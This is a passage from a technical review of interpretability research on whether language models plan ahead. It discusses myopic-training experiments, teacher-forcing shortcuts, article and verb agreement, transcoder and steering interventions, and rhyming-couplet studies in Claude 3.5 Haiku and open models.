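Multiplication gave a similar result with less artificial data. A model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers with 99% accuracy after ordinary training and 26% after myopic training. Wu and colleagues also varied the number of zeros that padded each input. These zeros add no information but give the model extra positions for computation. With longer padding, the ordinary model became more accurate, while the myopic model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model had evidently learned to use the extra positions for computations that it used at later positions.

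### GPT-2 on ordinary text

Ordinary text gives much less evidence of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a dataset of web search questions and text. They cut each passage to 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

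The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability than the ordinary one (as a geometric average). Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 for the ordinary model and 1.93 for the myopic one, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit even though training had never adjusted its states to help later positions. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up little accuracy on the current token.

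The loss at each position fits this account. On text from books, the myopic model had a lower loss than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text and the myopic model can devote all its computation to the next token. It soon fell behind as the ordinary model could use more of what it had pre-cached.

### The gap in larger models

The team then tested eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain more in small language models, but pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

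The trend is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 result because the team didn't train these models from scratch. They fine-tuned ordinary checkpoints on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens, once with ordinary training and once with myopic training. The checkpoints already contained whatever pre-caching ordinary training had produced. The measured gap would be too small if some of that pre-caching survived myopic fine-tuning, but too large for larger models if they needed longer to adjust to working without it. The experiment can't separate these effects from a real change with model size.

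A model trained on 64-token sequences also can't learn to prepare for an event 500 tokens away. Since GPT-2's disadvantage from myopic training appeared as the preceding text grew longer, longer sequences might produce a larger gap.

### What a small gap can hide

The myopia gap is an average over all tokens, so it can be small even when preparation is important for a few of them. If pre-caching reduced the loss by 2 on one token in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, the gap would be 0.02. A model could therefore prepare rhymes well in advance without much effect on its average loss across ordinary text.

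The gap also combines two opposing effects. A myopic model can predict the current token better, but it predicts later tokens worse because earlier positions did not compute information for them in advance. If the first effect lowered the loss by 0.5 and the second raised it by 0.6, the gap would be only 0.1, even though pre-caching used substantial resources. In GPT-2, the first effect, called the local bonus, is small, so such a large hidden trade-off is unlikely.

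But a model can do a lot of pre-caching even when the bonus is small, because a model with spare capacity can prepare for later tokens while barely worsening its current prediction. In the sine task with p = 0.3, the ordinary model's loss was 0.0030, so no replacement could improve its current predictions by more than that. Yet the myopia gap was over 1.

These measures also don't show what the model prepares. A pre-cached feature could be a word the model will write, a partial sum, a summary of a name or a record of the previous token. The language experiments measured loss, not how accurately a decoder could recover future tokens, so they don't show whether a decoder could read fewer future words from a myopic GPT-2.

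### Shared weights as a third explanation

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds another explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at some positions, training strengthens the weights that compute it, and the model may also compute it where it has no use.

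In one of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, the first ten tokens are random, and each of the next ten is drawn from whichever tokens were most common in the first ten. Tracking the most common token doesn't help predict the random tokens, but a model that learns to find it for the second half can run the same computation during the first. To test this, they gave the two halves separate weights and combined this with myopic training. The most common token then became much harder to decode during the first half. Restoring either shared weights or pre-caching made it easier to decode again.

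They also studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, but probes can still recover their state, though less accurately than that of relevant squares. They tracked gradients during training to estimate what produced this information. For the irrelevant squares, the 95% interval for the contribution from shared weights was 2.93 to 9.91, compared with 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and −4.69 to 2.74 for direct help with the next move. So information that doesn't help the next prediction doesn't necessarily exist to help a later one. These estimates come from a single training run.

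### Repeating the myopia test

Rofin and colleagues repeated the myopia test on language, but with tiny four-layer models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching.

The gap of 0.76 is more than six times GPT-2's, although these models are far smaller, so the gap evidently depends on more than model size. A difference in method may be one reason. Before attention can use an earlier state, the model converts it with the key and value weights. Wu and colleagues let later losses train these weights. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the conversion, so their models would get less training in how to use earlier states, which could widen the gap. The data and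 the amount of training also differed.

No published myopia test appears to cover a language model larger than Pythia 2.8B. The test requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of compute, and fine-tuning from an ordinary checkpoint instead gives an ambiguous result. It is therefore unknown whether the gap keeps growing in today's much larger models.

A finished model allows a cheaper but less direct test. Rofin and colleagues split the states at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B into about 16,000 features, removed one feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the following tokens. They summarized each feature, w, as a ratio:

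Q(w) = total change in later predictions / change in the next-token prediction

A feature with a high Q mainly affects later tokens, as a pre-cached feature should. Features with a very high or very low Q were more likely than others to concern code, mathematics or text structure.

The team then trained linear maps, much like those in Future Lens, to predict later tokens from the same states. At every distance they tested, up to five tokens ahead, the maps' reliance on a feature correlated negatively with its Q, so the maps relied more on features that help with the next token. If pre-caching makes future tokens readable, the maps should rely most on features with a high Q.

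Rofin and colleagues call this result strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It bears more directly than the myopia gap on why future tokens are readable, but it comes from one layer of one model, and linear maps may miss pre-cached information stored in a more complicated form. The result applies best to short-range decoding with linear maps.

### When teacher forcing removes the pressure to look ahead

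Next-token training may not teach a model to look ahead, even when a task requires it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) attributes this to teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the model the correct earlier tokens during training, even if the model would have predicted different ones.

The test case is a graph in which several separate paths start from one node. Suppose the paths are S → A → B → C and S → D → E → F. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the start S and the goal F, and has to write the correct path. Only the choice between A and D is difficult. The easiest way to choose is to work backwards from F, because each node has only one predecessor.

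During training, however, the model receives D before it has to predict E, so it can look up the connection that starts with D. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, its loss on E and F is close to zero, so those tokens provide almost no gradient. This largely removes the cross-position terms that could have trained the model to work out the path in advance.

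The model then has to learn the whole backward search from the choice of D alone. If the search takes four steps and each step could use any of ten operations, there are 10,000 combinations. When only the fully correct combination improves the prediction, getting some of the steps right provides no training signal.

In the experiments, models trained on 200,000 graphs fitted their training data perfectly but did no better than chance on new graphs of the same shape, choosing the right path about 20% of the time when there were five. This happened with small transformers trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. When given a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

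The same models learned the task when the researchers asked for the path in reverse, so the task was within their abilities. The researchers also tried replacing the answer tokens in the input with uninformative placeholders, which made the shortcut impossible. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs, models also solved new examples. These models learned the later nodes first, which suggests that they were working backwards from the goal.

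Next-token training can still produce look-ahead despite these failures. It produced pre-caching in the sine task, where no shortcut was available, and the path-finding models of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues encoded later nodes whether they were trained to predict one token at a time or several. The outcome depends on whether later tokens still provide a useful error signal once the model has received the correct earlier ones.

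Reinforcement learning might change this. In on-policy training, a model continues from its own output and receives a reward for the result, so a poor early choice can spoil the rest of the output. Hanna and Ameisen, who found that planning increased with size in Qwen-3 models, suggest that on-policy training puts more pressure on a model to plan, but they did not test the idea. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning has produced much better results on planning tasks than supervised fine-tuning. But those results could also come from better reasoning in the text the model writes, so they are not evidence that hidden states contain more about the future.

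### Separating prediction from preparation

If a hidden state must both support the current prediction and store information for later ones, the two jobs may compete. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model will predict text better if it does them in different places.

One model adds a marker after every input token and predicts the next token from the state at the marker. Later positions can always use the states at the input tokens, but they can use a marker's state for only 64 steps. The input states can therefore specialize in storing information, and the marker states in prediction.

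The marker also gives the model an extra step of computation, which could improve its predictions even if the two jobs were not separated. To control for this, Monea and colleagues trained a version in which the marker states did both jobs. The table shows the loss on held-out text.

| Parameters | Standard model | Marker does both jobs | Jobs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
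| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The separated model did best at every size. Its lead over the standard model grew from 0.042 to 0.068, while its lead over the control stayed at about 0.02. The growth in the first lead therefore seems to come from the extra computation, which can double the compute needed for each training step. Most of these figures come from single training runs, although three repeated runs at 131 million parameters confirmed the advantage over the control.

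As intended, the input states received a larger share of their training signal from later losses than they did in a standard model, and the marker states received a smaller share. When the team limited how far back the models could use their stored states, the separated model lost more accuracy than the control, so it depended more on information from distant positions.

These results support the idea that current and future predictions compete for the same hidden state, but the effect seems modest. Separating them gives a benefit of about 0.02, which is similar to GPT-2's local myopia bonus, although the two numbers measure different things on different data.

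## Testing for planning with words that must agree with a later word

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if "accountant" will come next and "a" if "bookkeeper" will, but neither noun is in the text yet. In the forum post *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, researchers investigated how GPT-2 makes this choice. They found one MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large that was crucial for predicting "an", but they did not fully explain the choice. Later studies have used the same choice, and others like it, to test whether models plan.

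### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model is planning for a later word, t:

- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of t that causes it to write t, at least one token after the next one.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make t fit.

The first condition is stricter than decodability. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 fails it even if a probe can predict the 8 from the states at 2. The model can produce each number from the one before it, so nothing in those states has to cause the 8.

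The second condition excludes facts that a model retrieves early and uses late. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the state at "Texas" may already contain a representation of Austin. If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the first condition holds. But the model can predict "is" without information about which city is the capital, so the representation probably doesn't affect the word in between.

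Correct agreement in the output is not enough to show planning either, because a model can choose the later word to fit the earlier one. It could write "an" for an unrelated reason and then pick a noun that begins with a vowel. When Hanna and Ameisen inserted "is" into a sentence that needed "are", the largest Qwen-3 models tended to continue with "1", even though the correct number was higher. An experimenter therefore has to show that the model represents the later word before it chooses the earlier one, and that this representation affects the choice.

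### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of prompts in which a short word must agree with a later one.

| Example prompt | Choice | Correct form | Later word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | a / an | an | accountant |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is / are | is | 1 |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el / la (Spanish) | el | pulpo (octopus) |

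The a/an set has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and 353 of them call for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers calculated recall separately for each article. Recall for "an", for example, is the share of prompts calling for "an" where the model predicted "an".

All the Qwen-3 models tested had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had zero recall because they always predicted "a". Recall for "an" improved at 4 and 8 billion parameters, but passed 0.8 only at 14 billion.

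The smaller models could have failed because they couldn't identify the noun. This is hard to rule out on the a/an task, since testing them with the correct article also gives them a clue. The is/are task is a cleaner check. Even when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, small models gave the right number, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

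### Transcoder features

To find representations of the later word, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate one MLP sublayer. It converts the MLP's input, x, into a long list of numbers, z, and then estimates the MLP's output from that list:

z = f(W_enc · x + b_enc)

estimated output = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here f is a simple non-linear function, and training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. Each number in z is a feature. The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer, but training penalizes active features, so nearly all are zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose scores it raises. They can also change z to a new list, z′, and add W_dec · (z′ − z) to the real MLP's output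 to see how the model's behavior changes. A transcoder approximates the MLP, so it can miss some of what the MLP represents.

The features also make it possible to trace a circuit, a map of which features activate which others on one prompt. In Qwen-3 14B, the prompt about financial records activates features for "accountant" at the word "is". These activate features that promote tokens beginning with "acc", which activate features that promote "an". The "accountant" features respond to the word in general, not only during planning.

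### Removing and strengthening the noun

The circuit suggests that the model's features for the upcoming noun lead it to choose the article, and Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing those features. They called a feature a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and clearly linked to the expected noun. They counted a feature as linked if it promoted the noun or its first part, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

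They set these features to zero on prompts where a model chose the right article, and multiplied them by five on prompts where it chose wrongly. Removing the features lowered the probability of "an" where "an" was correct, and strengthening them raised it greatly. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. Setting the same number of randomly chosen features to zero sometimes made the model's predictions worse, but strengthening random features never produced the improvement.

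The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default. A model can write "a" without having identified the noun, so the experiment supports the claim that the model plans ahead when it writes "an" but gives little evidence about whether it does so when it writes "a".

Strengthening the features also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models do connect the noun to the article, even though they often choose the wrong article. Their errors seem to come at least partly from not activating enough planning features, since far fewer were active when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. The two smallest models had few planning features in either case, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both.

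Most of the accountant features' effect on the article passes through later features, as the circuit indicates. The accountant features could instead be mislabeled article features that raise the score of "an" directly, if their output happens to point in a similar direction to the unembedding vector for "an". To test this, the researchers repeated the changes with all other features frozen at their original values, which left only the direct route. Setting the planning features to zero then did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it.

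### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The is/are results were similar. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters did badly when the answer called for "is", while larger ones made no mistakes. Removing or strengthening the planning features again affected only the less common form, "is". Features for the number 1 were more common than features for higher numbers, which could reflect how the models represent numbers or the transcoders missing some features.

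The Spanish test was much less successful. No model's recall of "la" exceeded 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them. Those few responded to the English word for the object, although English nouns have no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is weak in languages other than English and Chinese.

They therefore tried Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread". For each of ten sentences, they weakened the features for its noun and strengthened those for another sentence's noun. The share of swaps that produced the other sentence's measure word generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect. The direct route therefore matters more here than for "an", possibly because some measure words are close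 in meaning to their nouns.

Agreement planning doesn't seem to be a single general skill, since the same model can have it for English articles but largely lack it for Spanish ones. The couplet experiments in the same paper also showed little sign of backward planning.

### Whether "an accountant" is one unit

The model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, as it may treat "New York". Writing "an" would then be no more of a plan than writing the first token of a name. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", which a model is much less likely to store as a unit. This weakens the objection, though "there is 1" is a common phrase.

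Testing with made-up words gives a stronger answer, because a model can't have stored a phrase containing a word it has never encountered. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, ran such a test on three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Allomorphs are different forms of the same unit of language, such as "a" and "an".

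They first looked for the relevant sound in the token embeddings by training a linear classifier to separate words that take "an" from words that take "a". The training words all had spelling that matched their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". They tested the classifier on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", and it was right on 41 of 41 in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma, so it had not just learned to recognize written vowels. After they removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, a new classifier did no better than chance.

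Next they created 500 artificial tokens with embeddings that resembled those of real words, and varied only how far each embedding pointed in this direction. They put each token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and had the models translate it into English. The models nearly always wrote "a" when the value along this direction was set to the average for words starting with a consonant, and mostly wrote "an" when it was set to the average for words starting with a vowel.

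This experiment shows that the article can depend on the sound of the word that follows, even without a stored phrase that includes both. It doesn't show that a model can anticipate a noun, because the token was already in the prompt.

### Future Lens before an article

Kim and Lee tested anticipation on ordinary Wikipedia sentences, using a linear map from Future Lens. They applied the map to the state from which the model predicts a grammatical article, to forecast the word after the article. In late layers, that word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. The figure was much lower when they replaced the article with a randomly chosen token.

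The 90% applies only to favourable cases, because the team kept a sentence only if the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the word after it. The top-five rule is also lenient. The comparison with random tokens is more informative, because those examples passed the same filter. In Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were 82% before articles and 45% before random tokens.

The team then tested whether this forecast affects the article. They had restricted the map's matrix, W, to rotations and reflections, so its transpose, Wᵀ, reverses it. This let them carry the sound direction, d, back to the position where the model chooses the article:

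s = Wᵀd / ‖Wᵀd‖

h′ = h − (h · s)s + μs

The second formula replaces the component of the state h along s with μ, the average for the other article. At the best layers, this changed the model's choice in about 84% to 90% of cases for the small models and 86% for the 70B model.

Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the noun and use its sound to select the article. The intervention is strong evidence that the direction affects the choice of article, but weaker evidence that it does so through the forecast. Words that start with a vowel follow "an", so a map trained to predict the next word could learn to use the model's preference for "an" to predict a vowel. Reversing the map would then partly recover that preference.

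The layers where the intervention works add to this concern. In the 70B model, steering worked only in the final layers, later than the layers where the forecast appeared. In French and Italian models, steering the state after the last layer changed 75% and 66% of article choices. That state goes straight to the unembedding, so steering it must have altered the articles' scores directly. Hanna and Ameisen excluded this direct effect by freezing the other features, and a similar control would make the Future Lens result more convincing. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they haven't identified the exact computation.

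The sound direction also had little consistent effect when the researchers asked the models directly whether a made-up noun began with a vowel or consonant sound. A direction can therefore strongly influence one behaviour but have almost no effect on another that seems to need the same information.

### A breadcrumb can be part of a plan

Wu and colleagues distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs by whether a feature helps the current prediction. A representation of "accountant" at the word "is" helps because it leads the model to write "an" next, so by their definition it is a breadcrumb. It can also meet both conditions for planning, since it leads the model to write "accountant" and to choose a matching article.

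Evidence for breadcrumbs is therefore not evidence against planning, because breadcrumbs and pre-caching concern why training produces a feature, while planning concerns what the feature does. Myopic training removes any reward for helping later positions, but it would still reward a model for identifying "accountant" in time to write "an". Rofin and colleagues' finding that linear maps to future tokens rely mostly on features that help with the next token is not evidence against planning either, because a representation of the upcoming noun is such a feature when it helps the model choose the article.

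Pre-caching doesn't establish planning. A representation of Austin at "Texas" that only becomes useful two tokens later would count as pre-caching, but it wouldn't affect the model's choice of the word "is".

The breadcrumb explanation accounts for planning only a limited distance ahead. If a later word affects none of the next few tokens, myopic training does not reward the model for representing it yet. If the model formed a plan early and held it until it became useful, that plan would have to come from pre-caching or another source, such as shared weights.

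### Steering the answer to a question

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) intervened before the model had to produce the article. Their prompts had the form "Question: …? Answer:", with two examples showing that the reply should be an article and a noun. At the last word of the question, the model only has to predict a question mark, so identifying the answer there would not help with that prediction.

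The team chose 20 ordered pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". For each noun, they wrote 13 questions that strongly suggested it. They then added a steering vector at a single position in one layer. The vector was 1.5 times the difference between the two nouns' average states near the end of these questions. They tested this on 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

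Steering towards a noun made it more common in the answers, and the article before it changed to match in all 23 models. Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, although in some Llama and Qwen models it worked best at the question mark. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering the model towards another noun produced that noun much less often than asking a question that suggested it. Maar and colleagues suggest that information about the answer is spread over several positions and layers. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

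Maar and colleagues present the noun change as forward planning and the article change as backward planning. But every pair contained one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an", so the steering vector included any difference between states that lead to "a" and states that lead to "an". It could therefore have changed the article directly, rather than by changing the planned noun.

A small experiment with Gemma 3 27B partly addresses this. It used questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with answers that began "Now there". The team steered at the question mark between questions with the answer 1 and questions with the answer 3.

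| Original answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0.0% |

For the question about the keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When the team inserted "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the vector must have affected the number in some way besides changing the verb. This is reasonable evidence that the state at the question mark contains information about the answer itself.

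The second row supports the opposite interpretation, because steering there changed the verb in half the cases and never changed the number. A vector can therefore alter agreement without replacing the planned answer. The experiment was also small, with ten test questions for each answer, so one prompt as responsive as the question about the keys would account for nearly all of the 9.4%.

### Planning and improvisation in code

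An experimenter who uses articles or verbs knows in advance which later word to look for. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed criteria that can be applied to any later token in a model's output. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the same activations they receive. A feature counts as evidence of planning if it meets two criteria:

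- Future-token encoding: when the researchers project the feature's direction to the vocabulary, the later token is among the top results.
- Precursor influence: subtracting that direction at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

The team calls it improvisation if a feature encodes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token. They make no judgement if the later token already appears in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

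Testing every feature would be impractical. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens gives more than 40 million combinations of feature and position. The team first selected the 20,000–30,000 combinations that mattered most for the next token, then tested related features in groups.

In one programming task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second value. It wrote "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])", where the 1 selects the second value because Python counts from zero. At the word "sorted", a feature already promoted the token "1". When the researchers subtracted the feature's direction, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second value.

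By these criteria, the model was planning for "1" when it wrote the comma. But once the model closes the bracket, it can no longer place the "1", so a single changed token can satisfy all three parts of the precursor test. The feature might promote the comma and be linked to "1" only incidentally. The criteria also require only that the tokens in between change, whereas Hanna and Ameisen require those tokens to make the later word fit.

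Nainani and colleagues applied the procedure to 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B solved correctly. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. They found no clear rule for which tasks involved planning, and the model could switch between planning and improvisation from one token to the next.

The base version, which had not received instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. One task it failed was to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. Features for the correct token "2" were active, but so were features for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

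Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists in the base model. The tetrahedral example supports this, but the difference in success rates is weaker evidence, because the 13 planning tasks may have been harder. Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models and found no uniform advantage from tuning. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the tuned models were much better at choosing "is".

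## Testing for planning with rhyming couplets

In "an accountant", the article comes right before the noun, so the choice of "an" tests planning only one word ahead. Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance, because the end of the first line determines which sounds can end the second, and the model has to write most of the second line before it reaches the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, the distance at which the paper's probes had lost the signal in ordinary text.

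A model completing a rhyming couplet could write the second line freely and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose a word such as "night" in advance and write a line that leads to it. The finished couplet may look the same either way, so researchers change the model's states before the second line begins, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. They then check whether the rhyme changes (forward planning) and whether the words before it change to suit the new rhyme (backward planning).

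### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic published the first study of this kind in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace the origin of "rabbit". It resembles the transcoders in the agreement experiments, but each of its features can contribute to the outputs of many later MLPs, not just one.

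Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the team had expected the model to improvise. Features for the sound of "it" activated these word features, which in turn activated features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both versions begin with "His hunger was", but only the line ending in "rabbit" needs a comparison. In a separate trace of the word "like", the researchers found that the "rabbit" features promoted it through features for comparisons, so they affected both the rhyme and the words leading to it.

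The team also took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at one token after another, while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. They then injected "green" or "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model would normally write "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

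Suppressing "rabbit" is stronger evidence of planning than injecting "green", because the model had activated the "rabbit" features itself. The injected "green" feature may directly promote related words such as "meadow", as with "light" in the J-lens experiment.

It is also unclear how often Haiku plans this way. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they suggest that the transcoder may have missed some features or that the model may not always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that the test of different positions used a single poem and that the study doesn't give the steering strength. Maar and colleagues add that the study did not analyse the last word of the first line, so the line break may not be the only place where the model holds information about the rhyme.

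### Changing the rhyme in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it. Maar and colleagues ran a simpler one on the same 23 open models they tested on articles. They chose ten rhyme families, or groups of words that rhyme, such as the -ight words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the 105 first lines for each family. The team used 85 to build steering vectors and the other 20 for testing. To steer from -ing to -ight, they added 1.5 times the difference between the two families' average states at one token in one layer, as in the article experiment.

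For each pair of rhyme families, they chose the layer and position where steering worked best and sampled 1,000 couplets. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the steering vector, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, including those with 1 billion parameters. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

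Jacopin objects that the vectors differ in length between models, from 4.0 in Llama 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2B, so multiplying them all by 1.5 does not disturb each model equally. Hidden states also differ in size between models, so a longer vector is not necessarily a larger disturbance relative to the hidden state. The objection makes it harder to rank the models, but doesn't affect the finding that the rhyme can be changed in all of them.

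Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features instead of average differences. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked smaller Qwen-3 models to complete the couplets. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

These models represent a rhyme in parts. For a word like "stayed", one feature might represent the vowel and another the final "d". At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for that line's rhyme by −3 and those taken from a different couplet's rhyme by 7. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

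Both teams interpret these results as forward planning, because a representation at the end of the first line causes a rhyme several words later. But the model needs a representation of the first line's last word whether or not it plans. Changing the representation of "wing" to resemble that of an -ight word is much like editing the prompt. A model that selected the rhyme only at the end of the second line, using the first line's last word, would also produce the new rhyme.

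There is less evidence that open models choose a particular word in advance. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B between "night" and "light", two words in the same rhyme family. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in the smaller model and 50% in the larger one, a smaller effect than steering between families. The states seem to contain more information about the required sound than about the specific word, whereas Haiku had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit".

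### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

If a model plans its second line around a rhyme, the earlier words of that line should make a rhyming last word more likely, even without the first line. Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. For example, they checked whether the model, given only "And stood for years, enduring every", would still write "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick", the last word of the deleted first line.

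Some rhymes appear by chance, so the team compared the rate for the original rhyme family with the average rate for the other nine. The original family was more common in all 23 models. When a model had written its line under steering, the new words more often matched the new rhyme, at a rate close to that for ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that even the smallest models plan backward as well as forward, although the effect is weaker in them.

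Planning is not the only possible cause of the property this test measures. A first line about the evening sky may well end in an -ight word, and a second line on the same subject would favour "night" and "bright" even if the model had not planned a rhyme. Steering partly controls for this because it changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same. But the steering vector is an average over whole lines that end in words like "night" and "light", so it may carry some of the words' meaning as well as their sound.

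The test also doesn't show how early the preparation begins. A model could pass even if it started to prepare its rhyme only two or three words from the end. In "bathed in a golden light", for example, the word "golden" alone makes "light" much more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen measured backward planning differently and found little of it. They took two versions of the second line, one from an ordinary run and one from a steered run, and removed the last word of each. They kept the first line and continued to steer towards the new rhyme while the model filled in the missing word. If the steered version had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing it. The model produced the rhyme about equally often with both versions.

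Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models the steered version of the line with steering turned off. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the altered words did not force the new one. With the ordinary version, the rate was close to 100%. The test included only couplets that the model had originally completed with a rhyme, which guarantees a high rate for the ordinary version, so the gap may not mean that the ordinary line favours its own rhyme.

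Steering did change the words in between. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than lines whose words the model sampled at random. But a change in wording alone does not meet the paper's condition for backward planning.

The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had only the second line to go on, and even a slight bias in that line toward the right rhyme could affect the result. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering, which give the model a strong signal about which rhyme to use, so a slight bias in the second line might add little. However, their models produced the new rhyme well under half the time, so a second line that strongly favored it could still have raised the rate substantially. Together, the results fit weak or short-range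 backward planning in open models.

### The last word or the line break

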